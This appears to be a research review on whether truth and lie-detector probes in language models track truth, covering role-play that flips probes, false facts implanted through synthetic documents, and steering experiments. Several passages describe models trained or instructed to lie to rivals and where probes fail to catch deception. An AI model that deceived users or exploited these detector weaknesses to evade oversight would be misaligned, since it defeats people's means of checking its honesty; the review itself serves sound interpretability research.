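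The new probe still flipped. In one scripted conversation, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin held roughly steady on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but became negative on questions about the conversation's own subject. A conversation about the model's consciousness had the same effect, though the right answers there are more open to dispute. Replaying a script written by another model was enough to produce these effects. When two speakers argued for and against the model being conscious, the scores swung back and forth. A story clearly labelled as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

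Opposite-day training rules out one rival explanation, but the probe may still be tracking the beliefs of a role, because on opposite day the model reverses its answers without playing someone who believes them. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be playing a role that the conversation suggests, which would explain why the probe's scores change sign only on questions relevant to that role. Because the scores can change sign during a conversation, a probe validated at the start needs testing again later, on the topic under discussion.

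A probe can mislead after a single follow-up too. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on whether a model's first answers to trivia questions were right, then had the user ask again. When Qwen 2.5 7B stuck to a wrong answer, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer, and fell when the model abandoned a right answer. Tran thinks the probe tracks whether an answer persists. The pattern held on new questions in Qwen, had some support in Llama 3 8B and failed to hold up in four other models.

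### Falsehoods that a model has learned

To separate truth from default belief, we need a model whose default belief is false, and none of the experiments with characters used one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) made such models in *Believe It or Not* by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the facts were plausible recent events, some were subtle errors about science or technology, and some were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

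The researchers compared three ways to implant a false fact: a persuasive system prompt, a targeted edit of the weights in the style of ROME, and training on synthetic documents. For the third, another language model wrote tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and similar documents that took the false fact for granted, and the researchers trained the model on these mixed with ordinary web text. This method worked best. A model trained on documents that assumed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the false figure when it wrote code for a smart oven, and usually defended it when a second model pointed out contradictions. Prompted models also used their false facts, but often dropped them when challenged.

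Slocum and colleagues then trained an ordinary truth probe on the edited model, using true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, and applied it to the implanted fact. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Documents and prompts both met this criterion for most of the facts that were not absurd.

A probe that classifies 450°F as true is wrong about the world, though it matches what the model says and does. If training had completely replaced the old fact, a probe could hardly do otherwise, because nothing in the activations would mark the new claim as false. At best, a "truth" probe detects what the model treats as true. It may not even do that, since the probe also classified as true claims that the prompted models retracted when challenged.

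For a stricter test, the researchers looked for any linear direction that would expose the implanted falsehoods. They used synthetic documents to train Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false and 20 true facts, and added 20 facts the model already knew to the data for the probe. They then classified each of the 60 facts with a probe fitted on the other 59. Without the implanted true facts, a probe could have succeeded by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about somewhat earlier events.

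The model may still believe the facts that the probe flagged. When the researchers broke the probe down into features, one type responded to hypothetical scenarios and another to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have responded to those words. Behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. The model with the new law of gravity applied it to physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

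### What a belief in a model would have to be

Whether that model believes in inverse-cube gravity depends on what a belief is. Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier fails on negations, argue that a system trained to predict words could have beliefs. Evolution selects for reproduction, and animals form beliefs because knowing where food is helps them reproduce. Tracking truth might similarly help a model predict text, as it did in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, which learned to mark false pairs because this improved its predictions. But Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that probes will find such beliefs. On any finite set of labelled sentences, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being widely accepted, and training a probe doesn't favour truth over them.

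Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like:

| Condition | Requirement | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on subjects the model knows | Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on new topics |
| Coherence | Its verdicts on related statements fit together | Probes that fail on negated statements |
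| Uniformity | It works the same way across subjects | Probes that transfer poorly between kinds of truth |
| Use | The model relies on it when it produces text | Interventions along the direction |

No single condition is enough to show that a probe tracks truth. The probe that followed Alice's opinion of a film was coherent, since its scores for "positive" and "negative" always added up to 1. The probes in the stress tests are accurate on ordinary facts. Use is the hardest condition to establish because it requires an experiment on the model.

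*Truth is Universal* and Bao and colleagues later answered the argument by treating the failures as practical problems. In their view, probes fail on negation because the training data were too narrow or the model was too weak, and both can improve. The new probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* is some evidence for this view. Levinstein and Herrmann could reply that careful data rules out only the alternatives to truth that somebody has thought of, and the Did-You-Lie result on Gemma 4 suggests that there are more.

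Other researchers define belief more loosely. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for what probes and behavioural tests show together, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may treat a system as having beliefs when this helps to predict what it does. Slocum and colleagues measure the depth of a belief by how widely the model applies it, how well it withstands challenge, and whether the model represents it like real knowledge. Belief is then a matter of degree, and the model with the odd law of gravity can believe that law shallowly. But the measures can disagree, as they do for Open Character Training, and the definition gives no rule for weighting them.

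A more radical answer is that there may be no single believer. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) describe a language model as playing characters, including the helpful assistant. On this view, the default belief is the belief of a character that researchers have chosen to treat as standard. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* makes this choice openly, for safety reasons, because a user who reads that the Earth is flat gets the same misinformation whether or not the model was in character.

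The dispute matters in practice because it determines the labels. All four answers in this table are false, and a probe could be right to accept any of them, depending on what it is for:

| Answer | True in the world | Default belief | Role's belief | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Earth is flat", as a flat-earther | no | no | yes | yes |
| "7 × 6 = 13", as Nora | no | no | yes | left open |
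| The wrong bit, to a rival | no | no | no | yes |
| "Cakes bake at 450°F", after training on false documents | no | yes | yes | yes |

A tool that checks a model's answers for errors should use the first column of labels, and it will miss the cake example whenever the model is sincerely wrong. A lie detector should use the default belief, and it would be correct not to flag the cake example. A study of how models represent the characters they play should use the role's belief. In the shared-persona test, that label is the exact reverse of the default belief, so Did-You-Lie's score of 0.171 on Gemma 4 becomes 0.829 with no change to the probe. Lampinen and colleagues' flipped margins also change sign when judged against the would-be god's beliefs.

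## Whether truth directions change what the model says

A probe trained with the right labels may still read something that doesn't affect the model's answers. Steering and erasure can test this for truth as they do for other values, but success is harder to define. Steering "towards truth" could make the model's answers more accurate, or it could make the model accept more of the statements it reads, including false ones. Researchers have counted both as success, although only the first would help someone who wants a truthful model.

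### Early results

Marks and Tegmark tried to change a model's verdicts on prompts like the one about Chicago and Canada. They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements, where patching had shown a strong effect, and subtracted it at the end of true ones. Their measure compares the log-probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". It is 0 if the intervention changes nothing and 1 if the model labels false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. The interventions made Llama 2 treat false statements as true and true ones as false, and the mean-difference direction usually worked best.

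The push came several tokens before the answer, so it probably did more than raise the score of the word "TRUE". But it may have changed a verdict rather than a belief, because the labelled examples in the prompt show the model that a verdict follows each statement.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model say fewer false things. They trained a probe on the output of every attention head and selected the heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote its answer, they shifted the output of those heads in the direction from their average output on false answers to their average output on true ones. On TruthfulQA, this raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

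Stronger pushes made the answers less helpful. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful reply, so a model can score as more truthful by declining to answer, and the strength of the push has to balance truthfulness against helpfulness. The experiment also doesn't show that the selected heads are where the model represents truth, because Wang and Veitch's optimised edits later worked equally well on random heads.

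### Fewer errors on misconceptions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran a similar experiment with more controls. They trained a logistic probe to distinguish correct from incorrect TruthfulQA answers, then steered along its direction with strength α at every token while the model generated an answer. In Qwen2 7B they did this at layer 20 of 28, on 617 held-out questions:

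| α | −5 | 0 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The error rate fell steadily as α rose. The total change between the strongest push one way and the strongest push the other way was 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for random directions and −0.3 for directions at right angles to the probe's. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the direction, and not just on disturbing the model. Compared with the unmodified model, however, the error rate fell by only about 4 points, or roughly 25 questions.

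Cho and colleagues repeated the test on five more instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Across all six models, the total change ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points, or from 4.1 to 9.6 after they subtracted the effect of the right-angle direction. In the model with the 2.8-point change, the right-angle control must therefore have moved at least 1.3 points the wrong way, so the controls were not always as close to zero as in Qwen2 7B. The effects might have been larger with the mean difference, which Sadeghi and Becker found to steer truthfulness better than directions close to the best probe.

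An error rate also doesn't show how the answers improved. Many correct answers on TruthfulQA deny a popular belief or say there is no evidence for it. A push that made the model more sceptical in general would reduce errors on such questions even if the model used no information about which claims are true.

Two further tests of the same direction provide less evidence about the model's answers. Cho and colleagues erased the direction, which reduced probes to chance in all five models tested, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51. They conclude that the erased subspace is necessary for detecting correctness, but this result concerns probes and doesn't show whether the model needs the subspace to answer. They also used DAS to exchange several directions at once between correct and incorrect answers. The exchange worked best with one to five directions, so they conclude that the causal effect occupies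 at most five dimensions. Success meant flipping the predicted correctness of an answer, so this limit may not apply to everything that shapes the text a model writes.

### Specific and general truth directions

If one truth direction applies to every kind of statement, it would be a natural choice for steering. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama 8B, using one general direction and 14 that each worked for a single dataset. Their test set contained 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, taken from a different question. The measure was the change in

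log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

They added each direction to the output of the MLP block in layer 15 with a coefficient of −2. In their sycophancy data, they labeled lies as the positive class, so a negative coefficient presumably pushes the model away from lying, though they don't state which way the directions point.

The directions for single datasets widened the gap by an average of 0.05, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Adding 0.05 to a log-probability gap multiplies the odds by 1.05, so odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the correct answer become 3.15 to 1. A change this small can reverse the model's preference only when the two answers were already almost equally likely. Ying and colleagues describe the effect as a change in confidence that does not reliably flip predictions.

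The effects were largest where the model was already most confident. In the top tenth of questions by confidence, the specific directions added about 0.10 and the general one subtracted about 0.11. In the bottom tenth, where the model preferred the wrong answer, neither had much effect. The directions that helped did so mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

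Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the questions test factual knowledge, which suits most of the specific directions, whereas the general direction also contains variation related to sycophancy. In support of this, the sycophancy direction alone did even more harm than the general one. The second is that the model uses the specific directions, and the general direction is only their sum. This explanation is incomplete, because for small pushes the effect of a sum should be close to the sum of the effects. If most of the specific directions help, their sum would also help, unless a harmful one such as sycophancy outweighed the rest.

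The wrong answers were also not very plausible, since they belonged to other questions, and the model already preferred the correct answer about 90% of the time. An intervention that made the model attend more closely to the question would also improve this score.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

A single truth direction can combine parts that affect the output and parts that don't. *Decodability is Not Causality* describes an attempt to separate them in Gemma 2 9B, using the general truth vector t_G from *Truth is Universal*. The researchers instructed the model to answer incorrectly and worked with its layer 20 activations at the last prompt token.

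They split the probe with a sparse autoencoder, here one with 16,384 features. It rewrites each activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active that feature is. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activity fᵢ, then, apart from constants,

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, so w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ)

where w is the probe's direction. The researchers ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The other used the gradient of the model's output, which measures how much a small change in fᵢ would shift the gap between the logits of "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

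To remove a feature, the researchers subtracted fᵢdᵢ from the activation, then counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, with shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipping 8.5%.

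This might suggest that most of what the probe reads has no effect on the answer, but a further comparison complicates that conclusion. In this table, each row removes 16 features, and the figures are averages over five runs:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
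| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The top row comes from a method that uses both w · dᵢ and fᵢ. A feature that points almost exactly along the probe contributes nothing if it is never active, while one with a w · dᵢ of only 0.1 adds 2 to the score if its activity is 20. The features that contribute most to the probe's score also had the largest effect on the answers. Removing the whole direction t_G flipped 18.1% of them. The truth direction therefore affects this model's output, but the features a researcher would pick from the probe's weights alone do not.

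The method works only if the autoencoder preserves the signal the probe uses. The researchers also tried to split a probe that detects cheating in code written by Qwen3 8B, but 74% of that probe's signal was in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so removing features barely affected the original probe.

In Gemma, the flips went mostly one way. These are the results for 800 statements, with 16 shared features removed:

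| Answer before | Unchanged | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| "True" (710 statements) | 624 | 86 |
| "False" (90 statements) | 86 | 4 |

The ratio of 86 to 4 partly reflects how often the model said "True" to begin with. But 12% of the initial "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the initial "False" answers, so there is still a clear tilt towards "False". Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which means that 74 of the 90 flips made a correct answer wrong and the other 16 corrected a wrong one.

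Removing the features thus did not make the model honest. The researchers think the features supply evidence for "True", so removing them favours "False" regardless of the statement. They regard this consistency as a sign that the features causally control the output. But we would expect the same result if the features encoded a tendency to answer "True", whether or not the model used them to represent the facts.

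### An answer bias that looks like honesty

The same ambiguity can make a push appear to increase truthfulness. *The Truth Was Never Gone* contains a clear example from the game in which a model should reveal a secret bit to an ally and give a rival the opposite. In the version where the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, Qwen 2.5 14B lied to rivals about 64% of the time. Dylan Jayabahu, who ran the study, pushed its activations at layer 40 along the direction of a probe trained on ally trials, by up to about half their typical length. Every rival trial received the same push. The table shows how often the model told rivals the truth:

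| True bit | Strongest push towards 0 | No push | Strongest push towards 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 60.9% | 68.9% |
| 0 | 18.6% | 14.5% | 11.4% |

(These are the strongest pushes within the range where the response was orderly.)

From left to right, the model becomes more truthful when the bit is 1 and less truthful when it is 0, because it answers "1" more often in both cases. When the bit is 0, "1" is the false answer, and its share rises from 81.4% to 88.6%. The increase in "1" answers is larger when the bit is 1, so the total number of truthful answers also rises, by 49 in 1,000. A researcher who looked only at that total could conclude that the push had made the model more honest.

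Stronger pushes can determine the answer regardless of the truth. In a Gemma 2 9B model instructed to deceive rivals, pushing the layer 24 activation in one direction by roughly its own length made every answer "1", and pushing it in the other made every answer "0". The model was then truthful only when the correct answer happened to be that bit.

The probe trained on both allies and rivals reads the bit best, but pushing along its direction usually changed the model's answers less than pushing along the ally-trained direction. At layer 32 of the same Gemma model, when the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 36.5% to 52.4% with pushes along the better probe's direction and from 16.1% to 92.9% with pushes along the ally-trained direction. When the bit was 0, only one very strong push along the ally-trained direction made the model truthful.

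In models that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, the better probe's direction had even less effect. In Gemma, pushing activations along it by up to 1.35 times their typical length produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. In Qwen, a push of more than twice the typical length raised truthful answers to 56.9% when the bit was 1, but a push that large is weak evidence about how the model normally chooses its answers.

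Jayabahu also tried to erase the bit from the reward-trained Gemma model. Projecting out the better probe's direction left the model's answers unchanged, but a newly trained probe could still recover the bit perfectly. Repeated projection with INLP removed up to eight directions, but some information about the bit always remained. The unchanged answers therefore can't show that the model doesn't need the bit.

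### Separating a bias from the use of truth

Scoring true and false items separately shows when a push favours one answer whether or not it is correct, but that pattern doesn't rule out that the model uses the direction to represent truth. If it does, pushing every activation towards "true" also makes the model treat false statements as true, so accuracy still rises on true statements and falls on false ones. Jayabahu considers his own results compatible with both a bias towards one answer and a representation of truth.

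To go further, an experimenter can change which answer goes with "true". Suppose a prompt tells the model to reply A to true statements and B to false ones. A second prompt swaps the letters, and a third keeps the original letters but tells the model to lie. If every statement receives the same push towards "true", the possible meanings of the direction lead to different predictions:

| Prompt | The model reads truth from the direction | The direction encodes the verdict "true" | The direction encodes the letter A |
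|---|---|---|---|
| A means true | more A | more A | more A |
| B means true | more B | more B | more A |
| A means true, with an order to lie | more B | more A | more A |

Swapping the letters reveals whether the model prefers one of them. Telling the model to lie separates its belief about the statement from the answer it is about to give. If the model has come to regard a statement as true and follows the instruction, it should call the statement false.

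Existing experiments cover parts of this test. In the main version of the bit game, the letters for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so the shifts can't come from a preference for one letter. Rival trials also resemble being ordered to lie. When Jayabahu pushed Qwen towards 1 along the ally-trained direction, the model said "1" to rivals more often, which fits a direction for the planned answer better than one for the bit itself. The probe's readings on rival trials also fit this interpretation, since they tended to follow the prescribed answer instead of the truth (an AUROC of 0.285 for the true bit).

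But layer 40 of 48 is late, and the model may have already computed its lie by then. If so, a direction for the true bit could no longer affect the answer as the table predicts, even if the model had used the bit earlier. A fairer test would push at a layer where the model has computed the true bit but not yet its answer, and would use a model that reliably lies to rivals.

Free-text answers have no pair of labels to swap, but an experimenter can change which kind of answer is correct. If a push lowers the error rate on TruthfulQA, the experimenter could try the same push on questions where the surprising claim is true and the sceptical reply is wrong. A push that only makes the model more sceptical would increase errors on those questions, while one that helps the model use what it knows should reduce errors on both sets.
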